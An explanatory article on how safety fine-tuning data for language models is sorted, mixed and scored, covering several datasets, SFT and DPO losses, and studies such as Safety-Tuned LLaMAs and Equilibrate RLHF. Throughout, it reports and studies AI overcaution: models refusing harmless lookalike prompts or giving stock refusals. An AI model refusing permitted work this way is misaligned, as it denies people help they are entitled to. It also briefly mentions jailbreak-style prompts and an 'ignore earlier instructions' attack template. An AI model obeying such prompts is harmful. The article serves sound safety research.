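# Safety training data for language models: how harmful prompts are sorted into categories and what each category contributes

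## How safety training data is built, sorted and scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, which makes it fluent but doesn't teach it a consistent way to handle requests such as one for a phishing email. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Most of these examples are usually general data, which pairs ordinary instructions with useful answers. The rest is safety data, which shows the model how to answer harmful or harmful-looking prompts.

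A model trained on too little safety data, or the wrong kind, helps people cause harm, while one trained on too much refuses harmless requests. Developers therefore need to know which kinds of harmful prompt are worth including. To find out, they divide the prompts into categories, train models on different mixtures and score the results, and a mistake at any of these steps can produce a misleading result.

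### What one example contains

The simplest safety example is a prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI's post *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), about the document that sets out how its models should behave, includes a mild one. A user asks, "What are some tips for getting away with shoplifting?" and the ideal answer is "I can't help with that." The post pairs this with a harmless lookalike, a safe prompt that resembles a harmful one in wording or form. In the lookalike, a user who runs a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the ideal answer lists common ones.

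A list that helps a shopkeeper is also of some use to a thief. OpenAI accepts this and treats any abuse of the list as misuse by a person rather than misbehaviour by the model. A dual-use prompt is a request like the shopkeeper's, whose answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the given answer. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower

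$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training on the thief's prompt makes the refusal more probable after that prompt and also after prompts like it. The shopkeeper's prompt is very much like it, which is the main reason developers put harmless lookalikes into safety data at all.

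Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two answers per prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. An older method first fits a separate reward model $R$, which scores answers so that the probability of a person preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function, and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the separate model. It puts the language model's own probabilities, compared with those of a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before the training, in the place of the reward:

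$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while both answers become less probable. The shoplifting prompts suit DPO because OpenAI gives both a good and a bad answer to each, and the same refusal, word for word, is the bad answer to the shopkeeper and the good answer to the thief. The model therefore has to learn which prompts call for a refusal.

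General data preserves the rest of the model's behaviour during this training. When Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned a model on about 50,000 Chinese or Hindi instructions, they mixed in 50,000 English ones so that it would still follow instructions in English. Similarly, a model trained only on refusals has no examples to keep it answering other requests. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions, code or mathematics made it more likely to give harmful answers. Because general data and refusals have opposing effects, the proportion between them also matters.

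### Four ways of sorting prompts

The shoplifting question belongs, by harm topic, under property crime. That is the most common way to sort, and the one most datasets publish.

A second way to sort prompts is by whether they have risky content, malicious intent, or both. The thief's prompt has both, because it mentions a crime and the user means to commit it. A student who asks how a historical poison worked brings up risky content with no bad purpose, while someone who asks when a neighbour is usually out may have malicious intent but use no alarming words. Researchers who sort this way use the terms explicit harmful data (EHD) for risky content, implicit harmful data (IHD) for malicious intent, and mixed harmful data (MHD) for both.

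Prompts also differ in directness. A thief might ask plainly how to shoplift, while an adversarial prompt might try to get round the model's refusals by asking for a scene in which a veteran shoplifter coaches a beginner. Harmless requests can be phrased in the same indirect way, so sorting prompts by both directness and harmfulness gives four groups.

Finally, developers can sort prompts by the answer they want the model to give. In the simplest version, a prompt is harmful or harmless and the answer refuses or complies, which gives four prompt-answer types.

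These divisions cut across one another, which can confound comparisons between categories. If a dataset's weapons prompts come from a collection of attacks and its fraud prompts from a list of plain questions, an experiment that compares weapons with fraud also compares adversarial prompts with direct ones.

### Topic lists and who applies them

Three datasets show how much a topic label can vary in meaning.

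Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 14 topics in *BeaverTails*, including hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. They took the opening questions from conversations in which people had tried to provoke an AI system, and had a small model, Alpaca-7B, generate several answers to each. More than 70 crowdworkers then judged the question-answer pairs. The dataset has 99,734 distinct pairs, built from 16,851 prompts. Its headline count of 333,963 pairs is the number of annotations, an average of 3.34 per pair. The workers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, and about 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

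The BeaverTails crowdworkers labelled each prompt and its answer as a pair. A harmful question with an answer that defuses it counts as safe, and safe pairs fall under none of the 14 topics. A developer who wants the dataset's self-harm prompts therefore has to find them through the cases where Alpaca answered badly. One pair can also carry several topics. Labels for discrimination and hate speech correlate at 0.408, and violence overlaps noticeably with "non-violent unethical behavior". The second overlap is possible because Ji and colleagues counted incitement and detailed help with crimes as violence.

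Bhardwaj and colleagues built CatQA to test models, not to train them, and chose its categories before writing the questions. They took 11 topics from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, divided each into five subtopics, and wrote ten questions per subtopic with the help of a language model that had no safety training. That makes 550 questions, each labelled before any model answers it. Every topic has 50 questions, which makes topics easier to compare. Some categories overlap. Financial fraud is a subtopic of economic harm, while identity theft and phishing are under fraud and deception; weapons are under illegal activity, and weapon making is under physical harm. The list also includes "tailored financial advice" because company policies restrict it, though few people would consider it as dangerous as child abuse.

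*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is larger and more detailed, with 265,000 question-answer pairs, 19 topics and three levels of severity. Minor harm is something an individual can recover from without outside help. Moderate harm calls for a government or professional response, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. The scheme has no severe level for copyright offences and no minor level for human trafficking. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, topic by topic, from human examples and guidelines. About 28 annotators labelled the pairs jointly with AI, and Ji, Hong and colleagues credit this method with making the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails.

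Some categories still overlap. Economic crime and white-collar crime, for example, correlate at 0.55. The PKU-SafeRLHF team describes this as a trade-off, since finer topics are harder to keep apart. A classifier the team trained on its own labels reproduced the exact set of topics for 71.3% of pairs. It's hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the classifier and how much from categories that annotators could not apply consistently.

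The lists reflect particular views of what counts as harm. PKU-SafeRLHF includes "splitting the country" under national security and counts private talk on "reactionary topics" as a minor case. CatQA follows the rules of two American companies. A finding about "political" safety data from one list may therefore not apply to another.

### Two error rates

A safety-trained model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Each failure has its own rate:

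$$\text{unsafe rate} = \frac{\text{harmful answers}}{\text{harmful prompts}}, \qquad \text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{refusals}}{\text{harmless prompts}}.$$

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) and several large developers define over-refusal as refusing when a safe and plausible answer was possible. A model that declines to explain shoplifting but suggests where to get help with food costs has given a safe answer. The unsafe rate does not count refusals.

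Take an invented test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and four models.

| Model | Harmful prompts it refuses | Harmless prompts it refuses | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| B answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| C | 92 | 5 | 8% | 5% |
| D | 50 | 47 | 50% | 47% |

This example assumes that every answer to a harmful prompt is harmful. Model A has a perfect unsafe rate but is useless. Model B has a perfect over-refusal rate, which a model can get by answering every prompt, including harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023), a hand-written test for over-refusal, guards against this by adding 200 unsafe prompts to its 250 safe ones. Each unsafe prompt is a minimal edit of a safe one, such as killing a person instead of a Python process (a running computer program). Models C and D both refuse 97 out of 200 prompts,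 so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

Researchers disagree about how closely the two failures are linked in real models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) reports both rates for 21 models with publicly available weights. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, the paper's term for the unsafe rate, was close to zero ($r = -0.032$). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.30% of the toxic ones. The same rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both failures (0.80% and 0.16%), while Airavata, a Hindi-oriented model, had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%).

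That near-zero correlation is imprecise and depends heavily on one model, Airavata. With 21 models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.41. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.40, a moderate trade-off. Keeping Airavata but ranking the models instead of using their raw rates gives about −0.3.

Other studies found a much tighter link. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models, including proprietary ones, and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (September 2026) reported in *SSP-Bench* that safety and over-refusal were strongly coupled across 24 models. The studies disagree partly because they measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues correlated two refusal rates, and a model that refuses readily will score high on both. But Deniz and colleagues counted safe answers, not just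 refusals, as safe, much as Al Hasan and Biswas did, and still found the link. The choice of models probably matters more. Small models with weak training can do badly on both safety and over-refusal, and including a few of them will obscure a trade-off that is clear among better models.

These correlations don't show what happens when a developer changes one model, which is the question that matters for training data. Cui and colleagues provide some evidence on this, though they changed only the model's instructions, not its training. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo to be both helpful and safe made it refuse around 35% more toxic prompts and around 55% more harmless ones. For Mistral-large, the figures were around 20% and 10%. Because the increase in refusals of harmless prompts that accompanies a safety gain varies so much, a study of safety data has to report both rates. Developers also do this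 in their own reports. Anthropic, for example, gives separate results for Claude Opus 5 on harmful and benign requests.

### What a fair ablation holds constant

An ablation removes or isolates one component to measure its effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 general examples and 3,000 safety examples, 1,000 each on fraud, weapons and hate speech. When the developer drops the weapons examples and retrains, the unsafe rate rises from 4% to 7%. The rise may not be specific to weapons data, because the second model also trained on a third less safety data, and removing any 1,000 safety examples might have had the same effect.

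One solution is to keep the total number of safety examples fixed, for instance by using 1,500 on each of the two remaining topics. Another is to train one model per topic on equal numbers of examples. In both cases, the general data also has to stay the same in content and amount. In the example above, safety data fell from 13% of the mix to 9%, and that alone could change both error rates.

Every version must also start from the same base model, and that model must have room to improve. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers to OR-Bench's toxic prompts, so no category of safety data could show a gain on that model. Almost any category might show one on DeepSeek-R1-7B.

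Safety scores also depend on the judge, usually another language model that decides whether an answer is harmful. When Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judges on the same answers, the results correlated almost perfectly for over-refusal ($r = 0.990$) but poorly for harmful compliance ($r = 0.356$). Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other, so changing judges between two runs could produce an apparent tenfold improvement with no change in the model. Their hand check of 50 disputed answers doesn't settle which judge to trust. It counted 47 matches for one judge and 41 for the other, but they can't both be right that often about answers on which they disagreed. Deniz and colleagues found closer agreement, with two judges ranking models almost identically, though this is weaker evidence that judges agree on the size of a gain.

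The test prompts need to stay fixed for the same reason. GPT-4o scored 97.3% on the collection of existing safety tests that Deniz and colleagues used as a baseline and 68.0% on their newly generated prompts. A test also needs enough prompts. If a model's true unsafe rate is 10%, chance can move the measured rate by up to about 2.5 points either way on all 550 CatQA questions, and by about 8 points on the 50 questions of a single topic. Showing that one topic's data improved results on another by three or four points therefore requires more than 50 questions, or repeated training runs.

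Overlapping labels make it harder to measure what each category contributes, even in a carefully designed experiment. If researchers remove every pair with a hate-speech label from BeaverTails, the model still learns much the same thing from the remaining pairs about discrimination, so the hate-speech data will look less valuable than it is.

PKU-SafeRLHF is very likely a better training set than BeaverTails for the three models Ji and colleagues tested, but their comparison doesn't show how much its five extra topics contributed. They trained the same three models on each dataset, and the versions trained on PKU-SafeRLHF won between 86.5% and 92.3% of the comparisons on harmlessness and more than 80% on helpfulness. However, the datasets differ in their topics, their prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the method of annotation. The extra topics may have contributed to the gain,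 or it may have come from the cleaner answers, which had 32% less garbled or unclear text.

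## Safety-Tuned LLaMAs: how many safety examples are enough

The simplest thing to vary in safety data is the amount. Developers knew by 2022 that too much emphasis on avoiding harm could make a model worse. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many of Anthropic's early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They would recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.

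Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected their data. For the helpfulness comparisons, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the better of two responses. For the harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, and training then steered the model away from it. A model can do very well on these provocations by recognising that a request is harmful and replying "I can't answer that". Helpfulness is harder to learn, so the models over-optimised for harmlessness while they still had a lot to learn about being useful. And because workers always picked the worse response in the harmlessness comparisons, the data contained little about what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.

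The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts. This did not settle how much safety data a model needs, or whether ordinary helpful examples are enough to prevent over-refusal.

### The experiment

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) directly measured the effect of the number of safety examples. They knew of no public instruction-tuning dataset designed for safety, so they made one. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a collection of crowdworkers' attempts to provoke an Anthropic model. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote a safe answer to each question, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand. GPT-3.5-turbo also rewrote each question as an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house."

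The general data was a fixed sample of 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with machine-written answers. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to it and fine-tuned three models with publicly available weights: LLaMA 7B and 13B from Meta, and Falcon 7B. (The numbers give the size in billions of weights.)

Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harm scores started to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. The two other models behaved similarly. General ability hardly changed, as these results for LLaMA 7B show:

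| Safety examples added | Share of the mix | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

The first three benchmarks test reading comprehension, science facts and physical common sense. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of 300 prompts on which ChatGPT preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. The differences in this score are within the noise.

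This is good evidence that a little safety data doesn't make a model less capable, but it isn't evidence about over-refusal. The first three benchmarks are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answer options, so the model can't refuse. AlpacaEval does allow refusals, but few of its prompts sound dangerous.

### Over-refusal at 2,000 examples

Bianchi and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. The prompts covered five types, with ten of each, including double meanings ("Where can I shoot a photo?"), figures of speech such as killing time, and harmless targets such as weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of the prompts. With only 50 prompts, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but over-refusal also rose as the researchers added more safety examples.

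Meta had found the same pattern at a much larger scale. For *Llama 2* (2023), it kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increased the safety data from nothing to about 100,000 examples. Average helpfulness scores stayed level, and false refusals on ordinary helpfulness prompts never exceeded about 0.05%. Meta also tested 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack" (a sweet). On these, false refusals rose from 15% to 27%, an increase that a developer testing only on ordinary prompts would almost entirely miss.

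Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training set had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Its 20,000 general examples trained the model to answer, but mostly on prompts that look nothing like an attack. A model can fit such data by refusing any prompt that contains an alarming word, because few of the harmless examples contain one.

They did not test this, but later work supports them. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers identified the cues in harmful training prompts that came to set off refusals, and wrote 248 harmless examples containing them. They compared these with about 22,000 Alpaca examples as the harmless part of the training mix. Models trained with Alpaca strongly over-refused, while the 248 matched examples gave a much better balance between safety and over-refusal. So Bai and colleagues' remedy of adding more helpfulness data is probably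 far less efficient than adding harmless examples that contain the refusal cues. Developers have widely adopted harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Meta collected "borderline prompts" for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the WildJailbreak dataset includes far more than 248 harmless lookalikes.

The wording of the safe answers also matters, possibly more than the number of examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, returned to the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues and found that most of its refusals open with a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and then give reasons. They made one version with only the stock sentence, one with both parts and one with only the reasons, and trained newer models on each. For Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts was as follows:

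| Content of the safety answers | 256 safety examples | 2,048 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 52% | 84% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 61% | 65% |
| Reasons only | 29% | 30% |

Using eight times as much safety data made little difference to over-refusal as long as the answers gave reasons, but removing the stock sentence roughly halved it. Three other model families also over-refused less without the stock sentence. Kim and Kim think a fixed opening encourages the model to link refusal to particular words. To test this, they added the stock sentence only to answers whose prompts contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts containing that word fell from 88% to 72%. When it was "drug", "kill", "money" or "steal", compliance with the "shoot" prompts was 88% or 90%.

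Quantity may still matter. Kim and Kim used only 1,024 general examples, so safety data made up 20% of even their smallest mix, more than twice the largest share that Bianchi and colleagues tried. Over-refusal may already have levelled off at that share. The absolute rates are high partly because the judge counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal.

Dropping the stock sentence probably also makes the models slightly less safe. Kim and Kim describe the two versions with reasons as comparably safe, but on MaliciousInstruct, one of their two tests of direct harmful prompts, the reasons-only models complied more often in 13 of 16 comparisons across models and dataset sizes. The gap was usually a few points and at most nine.

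### Questions and instructions

Bianchi and colleagues also compared the original safety questions with the rewritten instructions by training models on questions, on instructions, or on an equal mixture of both. The models trained on questions became safer, but they complied with harmful instructions more often than the models trained on instructions. The mixture worked about as well as instructions alone.

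Safety data can therefore be categorised by grammatical form as well as by harm topic. A model trained on a thorough set of safety questions about burglary might still comply when told to write a guide to it. One plausible reason is that general training data contains many commands that the model learns to follow, while a safety set made up of questions contains none for it to refuse.

The comparison is imperfect because rewriting sometimes changed the request as well as its grammar. One of the examples the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo turned "Is drinking cool?" into "List reasons why drinking is cool," which asks for a one-sided case, although the original question allowed a balanced answer. Another turned a question about how to kill people into a request for a poem. Some of the benefit of training on instructions may therefore come from exposure to more kinds of harmful task.

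A more controlled experiment also found the reverse problem, in which a model whose safety data consists of commands fails on other grammatical forms. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mix with 1% safety data, either all commands or paraphrased into a range of grammatical forms. They ran each harmful test prompt ten times and counted it as a failure if any run produced a harmful answer. The model trained on commands never failed on commands, but it failed on 85% of prompts in the grammatical form it handled worst. Varied training data reduced that to 8%.

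However, failures on commands rose from 0% to 23% with the more varied safety data. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of safety commands and to the general data, which still consisted mostly of commands. Developers who diversify their safety data should therefore probably add examples in new forms and keep the existing commands.

Bianchi and colleagues also compared harmful instructions with questions about the model's opinion. Even the LLaMA model with no safety data usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a prejudiced claim, but it complied when told to write an argument for the same claim. Opinion questions are therefore a poor test of safety, and a safety set made up mainly of them would mostly train the model on prompts it already handles well.

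### How far the numbers carry

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites Bianchi and colleagues for the claim that a training mix with about 5% refusal examples is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. The 5% matches their upper figure of 1,000 safety examples in a mix of 21,000. But they never varied the amount of general data, so they couldn't tell whether the share or the number of safety examples matters. A developer with a million general examples would add about 50,000 safety examples to match the share, but 1,000 to match the number.

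Some evidence weighs against a fixed share of safety examples. In the experiment by Klerings and colleagues, 1% was enough to stop harmful answers to commands. Meta switched to preference data after collecting only a few thousand written safety demonstrations for Llama 2, because the model generalised from them quickly. The source of the examples also matters. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers mixed safety data into mathematics training for three newer models. With one safety dataset, a few examples sharply reduced the rate of unsafe answers, and adding more sometimes raised it again.

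The number of examples needed may also depend on model size. Bianchi and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters and said they didn't know whether larger ones would need the same number. Meta later considered model size when choosing the safety data mix for Llama 3. The 2023 models are also far weaker than current ones, so the figure of 500 to 1,000 is best read as evidence that the first few hundred examples produce most of the safety improvement on direct requests.

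The main safety measure had a flaw that probably doesn't invalidate the results. Bianchi and colleagues trained their judge, a small language model, to score harm from 0 to 4 using only conversations in which people had tried to provoke an AI system, so it rated ordinary answers to harmless instructions as harmful. Retraining it with 2,000 examples of normal helpful conversation removed the error, and the decline in harm remained. OpenAI's moderation tool showed the same decline. A more serious limitation is that the results are average scores rather than rates of unsafe answers. The model with 500 safety examples averaged 1.22 on malicious instructions, which could mean many mildly harmful answers or a smaller number of very harmful ones.

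The tests also left out adversarial prompts, which Bianchi and colleagues expected to defeat their models. Kim and Kim's retest suggests they were right. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 256 examples with the stock refusal and reasons, complied with 2% of direct harmful prompts but an average of 21% across four tests of jailbreak-style requests. The jailbreak-style requests also differ from the direct prompts in what they request, so their phrasing may not explain the whole gap.

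Bianchi and colleagues did not label their prompts by harm topic. They sampled at random, so each topic appears about as often as crowdworkers tried it. Perhaps 500 examples were enough because every topic needs only a few, or because refusals learned on common topics carried over to rare ones. Or the model may have stayed unsafe on rare topics without this changing the average much. The original experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, though researchers who reused the dataset in 2025 examined the spread of topics directly.

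## Equilibrate RLHF: explicit, implicit and mixed harmful prompts

Bianchi and colleagues varied the number of safety examples but didn't sort them by what made each prompt harmful. In February 2025, researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported that the number a model needs depends on this. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, divided harmful prompts by whether the risk lies in the content, in the user's intent or in both. They found that a few thousand examples were enough for bad intent, while safety on risky content kept improving up to 100,000. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's preferences between answers.)

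Equilibrate RLHF tries to explain why adding safety data eventually stops helping. In its experiments, the added data pushed models into what it calls an "over safe" state, in which a model refuses more often without getting better at recognising danger. The paper gives the example of two drugs with similar names. Acetaminophen is paracetamol, a common painkiller, while acetomorphine is heroin. A model that doesn't know the word "acetomorphine" can't tell that a question about it concerns heroin. Training that model to refuse more drug questions may only make it refuse questions about paracetamol as well.

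Tan and colleagues conclude that unsafe answers have two causes. A model may not know that something in the prompt is dangerous or forbidden, or it may know and answer unsafely anyway. They expect safety training to correct the second problem but add little knowledge. If they are right, training should quickly fix failures on malicious prompts that contain nothing obscure, but leave many failures on prompts that mention an unfamiliar drug, slur or event.

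### Sorting by content and intent

The study's three categories follow from this hypothesis:

| Category | Risky content | Malicious intent | Example | Prompts collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (EHD) | Yes | No | A user asks about trying phenazepam, a sedative with good reviews online | Over 1,000,000 |
| Implicit (IHD) | No | Yes | A user wants a program that automatically posts false information | Over 300,000 |
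| Mixed (MHD) | Yes | Yes | A user wants a passage hinting at the tyranny of a former leader whose name is a banned term | Over 200,000 |

The phenazepam prompt illustrates what the team means by missing knowledge. In one sample unsafe answer, the model mistakes the drug for an ordinary medicine and tells the user to take it daily. In an IHD example, a user says that everyone from a certain region is an idiot. The unsafe answer agrees, and knowing more facts about the region would not have prevented that.

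But Equilibrate RLHF gives a second unsafe answer to the phenazepam prompt, in which the model recognises the drug and offers to explain how to get and take it. The paper labels this answer "inadequate alignment" and the other "insufficient knowledge". So a model can fail on an EHD prompt for either reason, and the paper doesn't report how many of the EHD failures were of each kind.

Equilibrate RLHF builds its dataset from risk-related keywords, phrases, news articles and events collected from the internet, expanded with machine-written text and manual annotation. It uses the terms judged risky as the basis for explicit harmful prompts (EHD), turns the remaining terms into prompts with a malicious purpose for the implicit set (IHD), and combines the two kinds for the mixed set (MHD). To prevent leakage, it keeps the risky terms and malicious purposes in the training prompts separate from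 those in the test prompts.

A few topics dominate the EHD pool. Ethics and illegal activity have 300,000 prompts each, ideology and politics 210,000, and physical and mental health 100,000. Privacy and property have only 4,000.

The templates the team used to generate prompts blur the categories. The template for turning a risky term into a harmful prompt calls for attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and the full version has more than 1,900 variations. But the labelling guide lists deliberate attacks as a form of malicious intent, so a risky term inside an attack should count as MHD, not EHD.

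A different problem with the MHD template is that merging prompts can remove the explicit wording. One of its five examples merges an explicit question about committing murder with a vaguer one about making someone disappear. The merged prompt asks, hypothetically, about making a person disappear without a trace. It no longer mentions murder, so it looks like IHD by the study's definitions. Another example loses the word "bomb" in the same way. Some of the differences between the categories may therefore reflect how obvious a prompt's purpose is.

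### What happened as the safety data grew

The scaling experiment used Qwen2-7B-instruct, an Alibaba model that had already had some safety training. Tan and colleagues mixed varying amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples, then used GPT-4 to judge whether the model's answers to harmful test prompts were safe. Their safety score is the percentage of answers judged safe.

To separate the effects of EHD and IHD, Equilibrate RLHF varied the amount of each in DPO training. It used 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 IHD examples and, for each amount, increased the number of EHD examples from zero to 100,000. At first, adding EHD improved the scores on both EHD and IHD test prompts, so some of what the model learned from risky content carried over to prompts with bad intent. The IHD score then levelled off while the EHD score kept rising. Increasing IHD from 3,000 to 10,000 examples made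 little further difference.

The threshold of 3,000 is rough because the team tried only three amounts, and the benefit may have stopped well before that point. The number of IHD examples a model needs also depends on how much EHD it trains on, because of the early carry-over from EHD.

Adding 1,000 MHD examples improved safety further, to about the level of a model trained on a much larger dataset. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) later reported a loosely similar result after adding up to 5,000 prompts with several intents each to a fixed set of 10,000 safety examples. The share of harmless answers stayed above 97%, and the model's win rate on helpfulness rose to as much as 73%. In both experiments, though, the added prompts also made the training set bigger, so neither result shows that the same number of ordinary safety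 prompts would have helped less.

From these experiments, Tan and colleagues settled on 10,000 EHD, 3,000 IHD and 1,000 MHD examples. They also give the recipe as ratios to general data: between 1:30 and 1:20 for EHD, 1:100 to 1:50 for IHD and 1:200 to 1:100 for MHD. With 260,000 general examples, these ratios give roughly 8,700 to 13,000 EHD, 2,600 to 5,200 IHD and 1,300 to 2,600 MHD examples. The recipe's EHD and IHD counts are within these ranges, but its MHD count is below the range, at a ratio of 1:260. A developer who follows the ratios would use at least 30% more MHD than the recipe the team tested.

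The recipe's 14,000 examples make up 5.1% of the training mix, close to the 4.8% at which Bianchi and colleagues had already seen most of the safety improvement. But Equilibrate RLHF also held the general data fixed, so the similar percentages don't show that about 5% is the right share.

Training on 20,000 safety examples barely changed Qwen2's average score on 12 general benchmarks, which went from 79.5% to 79.3%, but training on 60,000 lowered it to 71.0%. Llama3-8B-instruct, the study's other model, fell from 67.3% to 59.8%. The loss was broad, with Qwen2 dropping from 66.2% to 58.6% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 88.4% to 78.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yet Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 100,000 safety examples without lowering its average helpfulness, which suggests that the number of examples isn't the cause. Those examples made up about 10%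 of Meta's mix, whereas 60,000 made up almost 19% of Qwen2's. The larger share may explain the loss, although the training methods and data quality also differed.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, has more direct evidence on the share of general data. It describes an attempt to improve safety by increasing the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465. The amount of general data stayed the same, so its share of the safety-training mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem. In a separate test that varied only the share of general data, safety held steady up to 30% and declined from 40%, while over-refusal fell until 50% and rose again at 60%.

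These percentages are far from the 95% general data in the Alibaba recipe, so they can't serve as targets for it. The best share also depends on what the general data contains. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on one safety dataset mixed with each of three sources of general data. Both the source and the proportion changed the balance between safety and usefulness. The ratios from *Equilibrate RLHF* are therefore a reasonable starting point for a developer's search, but probably not much more.

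The study also never measures over-refusal, even though avoiding it is the stated aim. It measures usefulness with the 12 benchmarks (11 according to the text) and with GPT-4's preferences on 1,000 prompts from two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of mathematics. Neither measure is designed to test whether the model answers harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### How much the token mask contributed

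In the study's main test, Qwen2 trained on the 14,000-example recipe gave safe answers to about 90% of 10,000 difficult prompts collected from Alibaba's search app, compared with 77% after DPO on 60,000 examples. But the team changed the training algorithm as well as the data, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone.

Ordinary DPO compares two whole answers. Every token in the preferred answer counts in its favour, including tokens that have nothing to do with safety. The team's algorithm, adaptive message-wise alignment, is meant to train only on the parts that made one answer better than the other. It needs a reward $r_t$ for each token $t$ and a baseline $b$, which is normally the average reward in the batch. In its simplest form, the mask is

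$$M_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \text{ is in the preferred answer and } r_t > b, \\ 1 & \text{if } t \text{ is in the rejected answer and } r_t \le b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and training ignores any token whose mask is 0. A refinement also ignores tokens whose reward is within a small margin of the baseline, so that slight changes in reward don't switch tokens on and off. In one of the team's illustrations, the rejected answer claims that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The mask keeps the false claim and the false conclusion, and drops most of the steps between them.

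The study also includes a run with the same 14,000 examples and plain DPO, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. These are the results for Qwen2:

| Training | Safety examples | Safety score, real-world test | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| DPO | 20,000 | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| DPO | 60,000 | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| DPO, recipe | 14,000 | 75.3% | 80.3% |
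| DPO with mask, recipe | 14,000 | 90.2% | 80.4% |

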